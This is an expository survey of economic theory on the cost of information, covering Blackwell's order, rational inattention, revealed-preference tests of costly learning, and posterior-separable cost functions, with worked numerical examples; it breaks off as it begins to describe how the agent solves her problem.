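# Axioms for the cost of information: posterior-separable costs, constant marginal costs and Rényi divergences

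## States, experiments, beliefs and the cost of learning

The economics of costly information studies people and organisations that choose what to learn before they act, and spend money, time or effort learning it. A firm can survey ten customers about a new product or a thousand, and a doctor can order another scan or operate without one. To predict what they will learn and which mistakes will remain, an economist needs a cost function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible way of learning. *The Cost of Information* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2019) opens with a 1985 remark by Kenneth Arrow, who called the search for reasonable cost functions "an important and incompletely explored part of decision theory". Much of the work since Arrow's remark is axiomatic, meaning that researchers state a few simple properties and prove that only one family of cost functions has them.

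### Experiments and posteriors

The agent does not know which of finitely many states of the world, labelled $i$, $j$ and so on, is true. Her prior $q$ gives each state $i$ a probability $q_i$ before she learns anything.

An experiment $\mu$ is a list of probability distributions over signals, one distribution $\mu_i$ for each state, so that $\mu_i(s)$ is the chance of signal $s$ when the true state is $i$. A blood test is an experiment in this sense, and so is a customer survey or a glance at the sky. The definition makes no reference to what the agent believes. Beliefs come in afterwards, when she combines the signal with her prior by Bayes' rule and arrives at a posterior $p$:

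$$p_i = \frac{q_i\,\mu_i(s)}{\sum_j q_j\,\mu_j(s)}.$$

The running example has two equally likely states, 1 and 2, and a test with two possible results, $x$ and $y$. In state 1 the test gives $x$ with probability 0.8 and $y$ with probability 0.2, and in state 2 these probabilities swap. The posterior probability of state 1 is $0.4/(0.4+0.1)=0.8$ after $x$ and 0.2 after $y$.

Each result occurs half of the time, so the expected posterior is the average of 0.8 and 0.2, which is 0.5, the prior. The expected posterior equals the prior for every experiment. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives the intuition: an agent who expects new information to move her belief in a particular direction should have moved it already. Conversely, any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior can be produced by some experiment. (To produce posterior $p$ with probability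 $\tau(p)$, the experiment sends the signal leading to $p$ in state $i$ with probability $p_i\,\tau(p)/q_i$.) An agent who chooses among all experiments is therefore choosing how to spread her posteriors around the prior.

### Ranking experiments without a cost

Some experiments are better than others whatever the agent uses them for. Suppose someone takes the result of the 80% test and, with probability 1/6, reports the opposite result. The reported result is right 70% of the time ($0.8\times\frac56+0.2\times\frac16=0.7$). Nobody could prefer this noisier test to the original, because anyone who has the original can add the noise herself. The Blackwell order, named after the mathematician David Blackwell, ranks one experiment above another when adding random noise to the first one's result produces the second.

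Blackwell's 1951 theorem, which Liang states and proves, shows that this notion is equivalent to two others. The first experiment ranks above the second exactly when it is worth at least as much in every decision problem, for every prior. It also ranks above the second exactly when its posteriors are more spread out, meaning that every convex function of the posterior has at least as high an average under the first experiment as under the second. For example, running the 80% test twice independently spreads the posteriors more than running it once. If the first run gives $x$, the belief in state 1 is 0.8. The second run then moves it either to 0.941, with probability 0.68, or back to 0.5, with probability 0.32, so the average is still 0.8.

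The Blackwell order leaves many pairs of experiments unranked. For example, it does not rank the 80% test against one that reveals the state half of the time and otherwise gives a blank. An agent who gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one does better with the 80% test, because she is right 80% of the time with it and 75% of the time with the other. If a wrong guess instead gives her −10 and she can decline to guess for a payoff of 0, the 80% test becomes useless, since guessing would earn $0.8-2=-1.2$ on average, while the other test earns her 0.5. A cost function still has to assign a cost to both tests.

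### The agent's problem

Let $u(a,i)$ be the payoff from action $a$ in state $i$, and $C(\mu)$ the cost of experiment $\mu$. The agent first picks an experiment, then sees a signal and forms her posterior, and then takes the action with the highest expected payoff at that posterior. She solves

$$\max_{\mu}\;\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \sum_i p_i\,u(a,i)\Big]-C(\mu),$$

where the expectation runs over the posteriors that $\mu$ produces. When a correct guess pays 1 and a wrong one 0, guessing blind earns 0.5 and the 80% test raises this to 0.8. She would rather run the test than learn nothing if it costs less than 0.3, though a sharper or a cheaper, blunter test may suit her better still.

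Experiments can have any number of signals, but the agent loses nothing by using at most one signal per action. If two signals lead her to the same action, merging them leaves her behavior and expected payoff unchanged. The merged experiment is a noisier version of the original, so it costs no more, provided that $C$ never falls as experiments move up the Blackwell order. Each signal can then be named after the action it leads to, as if it were a recommendation.

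In the earlier example of two runs of the 80% test, the possible results are $xx$, $xy$, $yx$ and $yy$. After a split result the agent's belief is back at 0.5, so the agent can follow the first run without loss. Merging $xx$ with $xy$, and $yy$ with $yx$, leaves one run of the test. The second run is therefore worth nothing for a simple guess between two states, and the agent will not run the test a second time if doing so is costly.

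Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, prove the stronger statement that under the mutual information cost, defined below, an optimising agent takes each action at only one posterior, because acquiring two posteriors for the same action would be wasteful. A record of how often someone takes each action in each state has the form of an experiment. If she is optimising and surplus information is costly, it is the experiment she ran, so an observer can infer what she knew from her choices.

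### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Two quantities from information theory supply most of the cost functions in use. Both originate outside economics.

The first starts from Shannon entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 as a measure of uncertainty:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Entropy is zero when the agent is certain and largest when all states are equally likely. With two equally likely states it equals $\ln 2 = 0.693$; at a belief of 0.8 it equals 0.500. The mutual information between state and signal is the expected fall in entropy, $H(q)-\mathbb{E}[H(p)]$. Both posteriors of the 80% test have entropy 0.500, so its mutual information is $0.693-0.500=0.193$. The mutual information cost, or Shannon cost, is a constant times the mutual information.

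One justification for this formula comes from coding. Matějka and McKay consider an agent who learns by asking yes-or-no questions at a fixed price each and may ask any question she likes. The entropy cost is then proportional to the expected number of questions she needs. Information theorists usually measure this in bits, with one bit equal to $\ln 2$, so the 80% test yields 0.28 of a bit. Another justification is axiomatic. Among the properties that characterize entropy, Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, single out one that distinguishes it from other reasonable measures: learning the state all at once yields the same amount of information as learning first which group of states it belongs to and then which member of the group it is.

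Entropy is one of many measures of uncertainty. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, count a measure as valid if it equals the expected loss from not knowing the state in some decision problem. Liang's presentation of their result shows that every concave function of beliefs that is zero at certainty is valid. Entropy corresponds to a problem in which the agent announces a probability for each state and receives the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true state. Variance corresponds to a problem in which she guesses a number and loses the squared error. Replacing $-H$ with a general convex function $G$ gives the much larger family of posterior-separable costs.

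The second quantity, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. For the signal distributions in two states it is

$$D(\mu_1\,\|\,\mu_2)=\sum_s \mu_1(s)\,\ln\frac{\mu_1(s)}{\mu_2(s)},$$

the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when state 1 is true. It records how strongly the evidence tends to favour state 1 over state 2 when state 1 is in fact the case. For the 80% test, result $x$ is four times as likely in state 1 as in state 2 and result $y$ a quarter as likely, so the divergence is $0.8\ln 4-0.2\ln 4=0.832$. If some signal can occur in state 1 but never in state 2, the divergence is infinite. Pomatto and colleagues accordingly leave out experiments that can rule a state out for certain.

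The 80% test has the same divergence in both directions only because it is symmetric. A test that gives $x$ with probability 0.9 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2 has a divergence of 0.368 when state 1 is true and 0.511 when state 2 is true. State 1 is easier to refute with this test than state 2 because the result $y$ is rare in state 1, which makes it strong evidence against that state.

Mutual information is also an average of KL divergences, which can cause confusion. It is the expected divergence of the posterior from the prior, which for the 80% test is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.5)+0.2\ln(0.2/0.5)=0.193$. The 0.832 is the divergence between the distributions of test results in state 1 and state 2, so it does not depend on the prior.

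### What Sims proposed

Entropy entered the economics of attention mainly through the macroeconomist Christopher Sims. Prices, spending and other economic variables respond to news slowly and smoothly, with a good deal of individual randomness. Economists had explained this with costs of changing prices, adjustment costs and delays. In *Rational Inattention* (2006), Sims objected that these explanations fit the pattern only with elaborate schemes that are hard to connect to observation or intuition. He also noted from everyday experience that most people come across far more relevant information than they act on, even when it is free.

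Sims's *Implications of rational inattention* (2003) instead treats a person as a communication channel of limited capacity. In Shannon's theory, a channel consists of a set of inputs, a set of outputs and a probability distribution over outputs for each input, so it is formally an experiment. Its capacity is the highest mutual information it can achieve between input and output. In Sims's model, actions can depend on observations only through such a channel. The agent chooses how to use it, so both the form and the amount of her uncertainty result from her optimisation rather than the modeller's assumptions.

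The 2003 model sets a fixed upper limit on mutual information. Many later papers, including Matějka and McKay's, instead assume a constant cost per unit. The two versions give the same choice formula within a single problem, because the limit's shadow price plays the role of the unit cost. They differ when the problem changes. If the stakes rise, an agent with a constant unit cost learns more, whereas one already at her limit can only redirect her attention.

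### Producing evidence and processing it

Sims meant his theory for information that is already freely available. His 2006 paper describes a drug company's chief executive who might approve a clinical trial of a new drug, commission a focus group on packaging, or step outside to see if it is raining. If the odds are even beforehand, each yields one bit. Sims thought that treating all three as bits drawn from a limited capacity did not help decision making. Maćkowiak and colleagues repeat another of his examples, a prospector who can learn whether there is oil underground only by drilling a test well, and whose main cost is the drilling.

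Pomatto and colleagues build their theory for this other kind of cost. In their newspaper example, rational inattention describes the effort of reading the paper, while their theory describes the expense of reporting the news in it.

The distinction affects which mathematical properties are sensible, starting with whether the cost should depend on the prior. Suppose the agent is already 90% sure of state 1 when she runs the 80% test. Her belief will move to 0.973 after $x$ or to 0.692 after $y$, and the mutual information drops from 0.193 to 0.073. This drop is plausible enough if the cost measures mental effort, since someone who knows a subject well has less to absorb from an article about it (Liang's example is a proposed change in the tax law). It would be odd in a laboratory's price list, because the laboratory does the same work whatever the doctor suspects. The KL divergence also does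 not depend on the prior and remains 0.832.

From the even prior, a second independent run of the test adds only 0.126 of mutual information, compared with 0.193 for the first, because the agent is already leaning one way. A laboratory would normally charge the full fee again. This is the idea behind the additivity axiom, which Pomatto and colleagues use in deriving the KL cost. Real costs often combine both kinds. An analyst who commissions a survey also has to read it, so neither kind of cost function alone describes her total cost.

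### Where the axioms go

Economists can use behaviour to narrow down $C$. The mental cost of attention cannot be observed, but in a laboratory the experimenter knows the true state and can record how often each subject takes each action in it. *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016) begins with the problem that standard choice data do not separate what people want from what they perceive. For example, a shopper who passes over the cheaper of two identical products may not care about the price, or may not have noticed it. With the richer laboratory data, axioms are conditions that choice frequencies must satisfy if they come from a cost function of a given type. Matějka and McKay give two such conditions, which hold (when at least three actions are in use) exactly when choice probabilities have the form that the mutual information cost implies. One requires that the relative odds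 of two actions stay the same when only the consequence of a third action changes.

The other starting point is the cost function itself. Pomatto and colleagues assume nothing about choices or priors. Their axioms are statements about $C(\mu)$, such as what two independent surveys cost together, and someone who has paid for surveys can judge them directly. For mental effort, no price is observed, so such axioms have to be judged by the choices they predict.

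## What choices reveal when the cost of information is unknown

An economist who wants to know whether someone learns optimally usually cannot see what learning costs her. It is very hard to tell from a single decision problem, because the experiment she chose may have had a low cost and all the others a high one. With several decision problems, the same costs have to explain all of her choices. Caplin and Dean (2014) use this in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* to find two conditions on choices that hold exactly when some cost function, of any form, makes the choices optimal.

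### State-dependent choice data

The conditions apply to state-dependent choice data, that is, how often an agent takes each action in each state. Let $A$ be the set of available actions and $P_A(a\mid i)$ the probability that the agent takes action $a$ when the true state is $i$. In a laboratory experiment, Caplin and Dean show subjects a screen of 100 red and blue balls, treat the number of red balls as the state, and repeat each decision problem 50 times. They set the prior and the payoffs, so only the cost of information is unknown.

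Bayes' rule, with these probabilities in place of the signal probabilities, gives the revealed posterior, which is what the agent must have believed, on average, when she took action $a$. Treating each action as a signal gives the revealed experiment $\mu^A$. The agent may have known more than this, for example if she ran the 80% test twice and followed the first result, but she cannot have known less. Caplin and Dean prove that any experiment that could have led to the observed choices ranks at least as high in the Blackwell order as the revealed one, because going from signals to actions cannot add information.

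### The two conditions

The condition of no improving action switches concerns how the agent uses what she has learned. For every action $a$ that she sometimes takes, and every other available action $b$,

$$\sum_i q_i\,P_A(a\mid i)\,u(a,i)\;\ge\;\sum_i q_i\,P_A(a\mid i)\,u(b,i).$$

Dividing both sides by the total probability of $a$ shows that $a$ must be the best action at its revealed posterior. Suppose two states are equally likely and a subject earns 1 for naming the true state. She violates the condition if she answers "state 1" more often in state 2 than in state 1, since she would do better by reversing all her answers.

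The condition of no improving attention cycles concerns which experiments she runs. Let $V(A,\mu)$ be the expected payoff from experiment $\mu$ in problem $A$, before subtracting its cost, when she takes the best action at each posterior. For any sequence of decision problems $A_1,\dots,A_K$, with $A_{K+1}=A_1$,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}V(A_k,\mu^{A_k})\;\ge\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}V(A_k,\mu^{A_{k+1}}).$$

The right-hand side is the total payoff she would have earned if she had replaced the experiment in each problem with the one she used in the next, and the experiment in the last problem with the one she used in the first. This reassignment leaves the total cost unchanged, whatever the individual costs are, so if it raises the total payoff, she was not optimising.

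Caplin and Dean illustrate the condition with two equally likely states. In problem $A$, action $a$ pays 10 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, and action $b$ pays nothing in state 1 and 20 in state 2. Problem $B$ has the same action $a$, but the alternative pays only 10 in state 2. Consider a test that is right two-thirds of the time in each state and another that is right three-quarters of the time. Their expected payoffs before costs are:

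| | 67% test | 75% test |
|---|---|---|
| Problem $A$ | 10 | 11.25 |
| Problem $B$ | 6.67 | 7.50 |

Suppose the agent's choices reveal the 67% test in problem $A$ and the 75% test in problem $B$. Her actions are all optimal given her beliefs, so she passes the condition on action switches. But she earns $10+7.50=17.50$ before costs, and would earn $11.25+6.67=17.92$ if she swapped the two tests. No cost function can explain these choices. In problem $A$ she gave up 1.25 by not running the 75% test, so that test must cost at least 1.25 more than the other. In problem $B$ she ran it to gain 0.83, so it must cost at most 0.83 more.

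If the data are reversed, she is right 75% of the time in problem $A$ and 67% of the time in problem $B$. She earns a total of 17.92 before costs, and swapping the tests would give her 17.50, so the condition holds. Her choices are optimal if the 75% test costs between 0.83 and 1.25 more than the 67% test. For example, if the 67% test is free and the 75% test costs 1, she nets 10.25 in problem $A$, where the 67% test would give her 10, and 6.67 in problem $B$, where the 75% test would give her 6.50.

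Suppose two problems differ only in the prize for a correct guess, which is $r$ in the first and $r'$ in the second, and the agent is right with probability $x$ in the first and $x'$ in the second. The condition then reduces to $(r'-r)(x'-x)\ge 0$, which means that subjects must become no less accurate as incentives increase (Dean and Neligh 2017, *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*). With richer sets of payoffs, comparing problems in pairs is not enough, because rotating experiments among three problems can raise the total expected payoff even when no exchange between two of them does.

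An agent with a fixed capacity, as in Sims's 2003 model, satisfies a stricter condition. Her feasible experiments are free and all others are impossible, so in each problem she should use the feasible experiment that earns her the most. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, prove that choices fit some fixed set of feasible experiments exactly when no single switch, of actions or of experiments, would raise the payoff in any problem. The data that passed the test above fail this one. The agent ran the 75% test in problem $A$, so she could have run it in problem $B$, where it would have earned her 7.50 instead of 6.67. A cost of effort can explain why she did not, but a fixed capacity cannot.

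### Why the two conditions are enough

Caplin and Dean's main theorem is that state-dependent choice data satisfy both conditions if and only if some cost function makes all the choices optimal.

One direction is short. Suppose the agent is optimising and runs experiment $\mu_k$ in problem $A_k$. She must do at least as well with it as with the experiment she runs in the next problem:

$$V(A_k,\mu_k)-C(\mu_k)\;\ge\;V(A_k,\mu_{k+1})-C(\mu_{k+1}).$$

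Adding these inequalities around the cycle cancels the costs and leaves the attention-cycles condition for her true experiments, which the economist does not observe. Replacing them with the revealed experiments leaves the left-hand side unchanged, because in each problem the revealed experiment yields exactly what she earned. It cannot raise the right-hand side, because the revealed experiments are no more informative than the true ones, so the inequality still holds.

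In the other direction, Caplin and Dean construct a cost function from the data. They treat the revealed experiments as goods to be allocated among the decision problems, one to each. Any reallocation consists of separate cycles, so the attention-cycles condition implies that no reallocation raises the total payoff. Tjalling Koopmans and Martin Beckmann showed in 1957 that such an allocation comes with a set of prices. If each problem had an owner who could buy any of the experiments at these prices, every owner would choose the one already assigned to her problem. Caplin and Dean use these prices as the costs of the revealed experiments and give every other experiment an infinite cost. An agent with these costs runs the revealed experiment in each problem, and the action-switches condition guarantees that her actions are then optimal.

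### Properties that choices cannot test

A cost function that makes nearly every experiment infeasible is hardly believable. Most applied work assumes that experiments higher in the Blackwell order cost at least as much as lower ones, that costs are mixture convex, and that learning nothing is free. Caplin and Dean's second theorem is that state-dependent choice data cannot test these assumptions, because if any cost function explains the choices, then one with all three properties does too.

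We can add a missing property to a cost function without changing the agent's choices. If a noisy experiment costs more than a sharper one, the agent has no reason to run it, and she still has none if its cost falls to that of the sharper one. Now suppose that tossing a coin to decide which of two experiments to run costs more than the average of their costs. The expected payoff from the coin toss is the average of their payoffs, so even at the average cost it would never beat the better of the two. If learning nothing has a positive cost, subtracting that amount from the cost of every experiment doesn't change how any two experiments compare.

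The assumptions may still be false. Caplin and Dean point out that a person might have access only to certain signals, or might be unable to throw away information she already has. Her choices cannot reveal this, so assuming mixture convexity rules out no behavior that a cost function without it would allow.

The same is not quite true of the stronger assumption that more information always costs strictly more. In a counterexample from Caplin and Dean, two states are equally likely, action $a$ pays 10 only in state 1, action $b$ pays 10 only in state 2, and action $c$ pays 7.5 in both. The agent takes only $a$ and $b$, and she chooses correctly three-quarters of the time. She earns 7.5 on average, the same as she would get from taking $c$ without learning anything, so her experiment must have cost nothing. The example depends on this exact tie, because if $c$ paid 7.4, the experiment could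 cost up to 0.1.

### How closely choices pin down the cost

In the two-problem example, the data that passed put the difference in cost between the two tests at 0.83 to 1.25. If learning nothing is free, they also bound each cost separately. The agent ran the 75% test in problem $A$, where always taking $b$ would have earned her 10, so that test costs at most 1.25. The 67% test costs at least 0.83 less than the 75% test, so it costs at most 0.42.

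Observing choices in more decision problems gives tighter bounds on the cost of information. Suppose the agent can run the 80% test at a cost of 0.1 and has no other way to learn. The test raises her chance of guessing the state by 0.3, so she runs it when the prize for a correct guess exceeds one-third. An economist who sees her guess blindly for a prize of 0.3 and run the test for a prize of 0.4 can conclude that it costs between 0.09 and 0.12. Prizes closer together would narrow the range. For experiments that she never runs, the data give only a lower bound on the cost.

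### Preferences over menus

A different kind of data, the agent's ranking of menus, identifies the cost completely. A menu is a set of actions from which she will later pick one. In *Rationally inattentive preferences and hidden information costs* (de Oliveira, Denti and colleagues, 2017), the agent chooses a menu, learns what she wants to learn and then picks an action. The economist observes only how she ranks menus, or what sure payoff she would accept in place of each one. An agent with a higher cost of learning will place a relatively higher value on menus that she can use well without learning much.

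They give seven axioms that hold exactly when the agent values each menu $F$ at

$$W(F)=\max_\mu\,[V(F,\mu)-C(\mu)]$$

for some utility function, prior and cost. Three of the axioms are technical: her ranking is complete and consistent, it is continuous, and the scale of outcomes is unbounded. Two others are easy to accept. Adding an action to a menu never makes it worse, and adding an action that is no better in any state than one already on the menu never makes it better.

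The remaining two axioms concern menus that depend on a coin toss, and they reflect the cost of information. Suppose a coin will decide whether the agent's payoff comes from menu $F$ or menu $G$, and that it lands only after she has learned and chosen one action from each. If she is indifferent between $F$ and $G$, then under the axiom of aversion to contingent planning she likes this arrangement no better than having $F$ for certain. She would rather have the coin land first, so that she knows which menu she is learning for. Under the other axiom, if the coin leads either to a menu or to a single fixed action, changing the fixed action must not change how she ranks the menus, since she needs no information to use it.

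For the agent with only the 80% test, a menu that lets her guess the state for a prize of 1 is worth $0.8-0.1=0.7$, the same as a sure payoff of 0.7. If a fair coin decides between the two before she learns anything, the gamble is also worth 0.7, because she runs the test only when she needs it. If the coin is tossed after her chance to run the test, her best plan is to run it anyway, which gives her $\tfrac12(0.8)+\tfrac12(0.7)-0.1=0.65$. The late toss lowers her payoff by 0.05, half the cost of the test, because she runs the test every time instead of half the time. Her preference for the early toss reveals the hidden cost, since the timing would not matter to her if the test were free. An agent who always receives the same free information is indifferent to the timing of any such toss. An agent who can choose among several free experiments is indifferent when the toss is between a menu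 and a fixed action, but she may still prefer an early toss when it is between two menus that call for different information.

The willingness to pay for menus also gives an explicit formula for the cost. The agent could have run experiment $\mu$ with any menu $F$, so $W(F)\ge V(F,\mu)-C(\mu)$, and therefore $C(\mu)\ge V(F,\mu)-W(F)$. Each menu thus gives a lower bound on the cost, and de Oliveira and colleagues prove that the highest of these bounds is the cost itself:

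$$C(\mu)=\sup_F\,[V(F,\mu)-W(F)].$$

For the 80% test, the guessing menu with a prize of 1 gives $0.8-0.7=0.1$, which is the true cost.

The formula gives the only cost function that explains the ranking and has the three properties that Caplin and Dean found untestable. This function can assign costs to tests the agent cannot run. In the example, she has no 70% test, but the formula gives it a cost of 0.067. This is two-thirds of the cost of the 80% test, because running the 80% test two-thirds of the time and guessing otherwise gives the right answer 70% of the time. Her preferences over menus would be the same whether or not she could buy the 70% test at that price. The paper leaves open whether state-dependent choice data can also identify a unique cost function with the three properties.

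### What remains undetermined

All these results hold the prior fixed. Caplin and Dean allow the cost of an experiment to depend freely on the prior, so an agent's choices at one prior put no limit on her costs at another. Dean and Neligh note that the attention-cycles condition therefore "has no bite" when only the prior changes. A subject could study the screen carefully when the odds are even and hardly look when they are 60 to 40, or do the reverse. Either pattern would fit some cost function as long as she used what she learned correctly.

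When the economist sees only the final action, the conditions also cannot distinguish an agent who runs one experiment from one who learns in several steps and decides after each whether to go on. Caplin and Dean show that the same two conditions characterize both.

Optimal learning is harder to refute when the economist doesn't know the payoffs either, but Caplin and Dean give an example in which the choices rule it out for any payoffs and any prior. There are two prizes, $x$ and $y$. Action $a$ gives $x$ in state 1 and $y$ in state 2, action $b$ gives the opposite, and action $c$ always gives $x$. When all three are available, the agent takes $a$ in state 1 and $b$ in state 2, so she always gets $x$ and evidently prefers it. She could have had $x$ without learning anything by taking $c$, so learning the state must be free for her. Yet when only $a$ and $b$ are available, she always takes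 $a$ and so gets $y$ in state 2.

That example needs two menus. Lipnowski and Ravid (2023) show in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs* that with only one menu, even an economist who knows the cost function exactly can predict almost nothing without knowing the payoffs. Any pattern of choices that the agent could produce at finite cost is arbitrarily close to one that is optimal for some payoffs. But if the known cost function is smooth enough, the agent's choices from one menu often determine what she will choose from every smaller menu contained in it.

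Showing that the cost function has a particular formula requires more axioms than showing that one exists. *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences* (De Oliveira and Mensch, 2026) adds two axioms to the seven for menus. The two new axioms restrict the cost to the posterior-separable family, apart from some functions with kinks.

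## Posterior-separable costs and how an agent chooses under them

Under a posterior-separable cost, the agent in effect pays for her beliefs one at a time. Each belief $p$ has a price $G(p)$, and an experiment costs the expected price of the posteriors it leads to, minus the price of the belief she already holds:

$$C(\mu)=\mathbb{E}[G(p)]-G(q).$$

An uninformative experiment leaves her belief at the prior $q$ and has zero cost. Posteriors average to the prior, so if $G$ is convex, its average over the posteriors is at least $G(q)$ and no experiment has a negative cost. Conversely, if no experiment has a negative cost at any prior, $G$ must be convex. The statistician Morris DeGroot proved this converse in 1962, and *Contracts for acquiring information* (2021) relies on it.

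In *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2017) explain the formula graphically. For two states, they plot $G$ against the probability of state 1. If an experiment leads to two posteriors, they draw a chord between the corresponding points on the graph. The cost is the height of the chord above the graph at the prior. In their example, the prior is 0.5, and the agent ends with a belief of 0.8 a quarter of the time and 0.4 the rest of the time. With $G=-H$, the chord is at −0.630 at the prior and the graph is at −0.693, so the cost is 0.063.

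Adding a linear function to $G$ leaves the cost unchanged, because a linear function has the same average over the posteriors as it has at the prior. One can therefore choose the linear function so that the sum is zero at the prior and non-negative everywhere else, as de Oliveira and Mensch do. For the Shannon cost, this sum is the KL divergence of $p$ from $q$. For a general smooth $G$, it is the Bregman divergence, which is $G(p)$ minus the value at $p$ of the tangent to $G$ at $q$.

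### The uniform and invariant subclasses

The definition allows $G$ to vary with the prior. A uniformly posterior-separable cost, such as the Shannon cost, uses the same $G$ at every prior. The KL cost is posterior-separable but not uniformly so. Pomatto and colleagues show that for any fixed prior it equals the expected change in a function of beliefs, but that function depends on the prior. Denti points out in *Posterior Separable Cost of Information* that an economist who observes choices at only one prior cannot tell whether a posterior-separable cost is uniformly so.

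The published version of the 2017 paper, Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2022), adds a third class, the invariant posterior-separable costs, under which learning depends only on the agent's uncertainty about payoffs. Suppose a patient is healthy with probability 1/2 and has either of two strains of an infection with probability 1/4 each. The strains need the same treatment, so the doctor cares only whether the patient is infected. Under the Shannon cost with multiplier 1, a test that reveals only this costs 0.693 whether the economist models the strains as two states or as one. With $G(p)=\sum_i p_i^2$ instead, the same test costs 0.375 if the strains are separate states and 0.5 if they are combined, so the doctor's predicted behaviour depends on a distinction that does not matter to her. Caplin and colleagues prove that the Shannon cost is the only uniformly posterior-separable cost under which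 choices never depend on such distinctions.

### Examples of G

The physicist Constantino Tsallis proposed a generalisation of entropy in 1988 that gives a one-parameter family of costs:

$$G(p)=\frac{\sum_i p_i^{\sigma}-1}{\sigma-1},\qquad \sigma>0,\ \sigma\neq 1.$$

As $\sigma$ approaches 1 this becomes $-H$, the Shannon case, and $\sigma=2$ gives the sum of squares from the infection example.

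When the states are numbers, such as the demand for a product, another common choice is to make the cost proportional to the expected fall in the variance of the unknown number. Mensch and Malik (2024), in *Posterior-Mean Separable Costs of Information Acquisition*, note that by the law of total variance this fall equals the variance of the posterior mean. The cost of an experiment therefore depends only on how much it moves the agent's expectation, and with more than two states an informative experiment can be free. For example, if demand is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, an experiment that reveals only whether it is 1 leaves expected demand at 1 in either case, so it is free. Caplin and colleagues rule such cases out by requiring $G$ to be strictly convex, which makes every informative experiment costly.

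The table compares three of these functions on two tests that the Blackwell order does not rank: the 80% test and the test that reveals the state half the time. The prior is even, the two states are the numbers 0 and 1, and each multiplier is 1.

| Cost | 80% test | Reveals the state half of the time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsallis, $\sigma=\tfrac12$ | 0.145 | 0.414 | 2.9 |
| Shannon | 0.193 | 0.347 | 1.8 |
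| Variance | 0.090 | 0.125 | 1.4 |

The multiplier is a free parameter, so only the ratios are comparable across rows. They differ because $G$ rises more steeply near certainty under some costs than others. Under the Shannon cost and the Tsallis cost with $\sigma=\tfrac12$, the slope becomes infinite there, so the agent never learns the state for certain, however much is at stake. Under the variance cost the slope stays finite, so she learns the state for certain if the stakes are high enough.

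None of these functions makes similar states costlier to tell apart than dissimilar ones. The variance cost makes dissimilar states costlier to tell apart, so learning whether demand is 0 or 2 costs more than learning whether it is 0 or 1. The Tsallis and Shannon costs treat all states alike. Hébert and Woodford (2020), in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, object to the Shannon cost for treating states this way. In a typical perception experiment, a subject watches a field of moving dots and says whether they are drifting left or right. Under the Shannon cost, she would be equally accurate for all leftward drifts, however weak, and her answers would change abruptly at zero drift. But people's answers change gradually as the drift weakens and reverses.

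Hébert and Woodford's solution is to group similar states into neighbourhoods, which may overlap, and to make it costly to tell states apart only within a neighbourhood. They start from a uniformly posterior-separable cost and add assumptions about these groups. One concerns a signal that separates two states jointly from all the others, without distinguishing between the two. It must cost as much as separating each of them individually, added together, if they share no neighbourhood, and less if they do. Another lets the economist split a state that belongs to several neighbourhoods into copies, one for each, without changing the cost. If it is also harmless to merge states that belong to the same neighbourhoods and that the signal doesn't distinguish, then up to a linear function

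$$G(p)=-\sum_{N} c_N\,p(N)\,H(p\mid N),$$

where $p(N)$ is the probability of neighbourhood $N$, $H(p\mid N)$ is the entropy of beliefs within it, and $c_N$ is a constant. A single neighbourhood containing every state gives back the Shannon cost.

For example, suppose a patient's blood pressure is low, normal or high with equal probability. Low and normal form one neighbourhood, normal and high form another, and both constants are 1. Finding out whether the pressure is low costs 0.462, while finding out whether it is normal costs 0.924, because the agent has to distinguish normal from a neighbour on each side. Under the Shannon cost, finding out either one costs 0.637.

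Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2025), in *Modeling information acquisition*, propose another way to represent similarity, which they call nested Shannon entropy. The agent first learns which group of similar states contains the true state, then learns about the states within that group.

### Mixture linearity

Every posterior-separable cost is mixture linear. Suppose a coin decides whether the agent runs experiment $\mu$, with probability $\alpha$, or experiment $\nu$, and she sees which one she is running. Her chance of ending at any posterior is then $\alpha$ times its chance under $\mu$ plus $1-\alpha$ times its chance under $\nu$. The expected value of $G$ averages in the same way, so

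$$C(\text{mixture})=\alpha\,C(\mu)+(1-\alpha)\,C(\nu).$$

The 80% test has a Shannon cost of 0.193, and a test that always reveals the state costs 0.693. Choosing between them with a fair coin costs the average, 0.443. Running the 80% test one time in three and otherwise learning nothing costs a third of 0.193. Not every cost function averages in this way. If the cost were the square of mutual information, running the 80% test half of the time would cost a quarter of its full cost rather than half.

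Mixture linearity nearly characterises the class. Take two states and a cost that depends only on the distribution of posteriors. Pick two posteriors below the prior, $l$ and $l'$, and two above it, $r$ and $r'$. In suitable proportions, mixing the experiment that leads to $l$ or $r$ with the one that leads to $l'$ or $r'$ produces the same distribution over the four posteriors as mixing the $l,r'$ experiment with the $l',r$ experiment. The two mixtures therefore have the same cost. By linearity, each mixture's cost is the weighted average of the costs of its two experiments, so the two averages must be equal. After rescaling, this equality is the condition for a function of $l$ and $r$ to split into a function of $l$ plus a function of $r$, so each posterior can be given its own cost.

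Mensch (2018), in *Cardinal Representations of Information*, proves a general version for a fixed prior, starting from a ranking of experiments rather than a numerical cost. The ranking must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for preferences over lotteries. The crucial axiom is that mixing two experiments with the same third experiment, in the same proportions, never reverses their order. Mensch also assumes that the ranking is continuous, is indifferent to randomisation, and agrees with the Blackwell order. An essentially unique posterior-separable cost then represents the ranking. Conditions on choices, rather than on the cost, can also single out posterior-separable costs.

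### Solving the agent's problem

Posterior separability makes the agent's problem much easier, because both her payoff and her cost are now averages over posteriors. Let $B(p)=\max_a\sum_i p_i\,u(a,i)$ be the most she can expect to earn at belief $p$, and call

$$N(p)=B(p)-G(p)$$

the net payoff at $p$. Her total payoff from an experiment is $\mathbb{E}[N(p)]+G(q)$. The last term does not depend on what she does, so she chooses posteriors that average to $q$ and make the average of $N$ as large as possible. She can do this in three steps:

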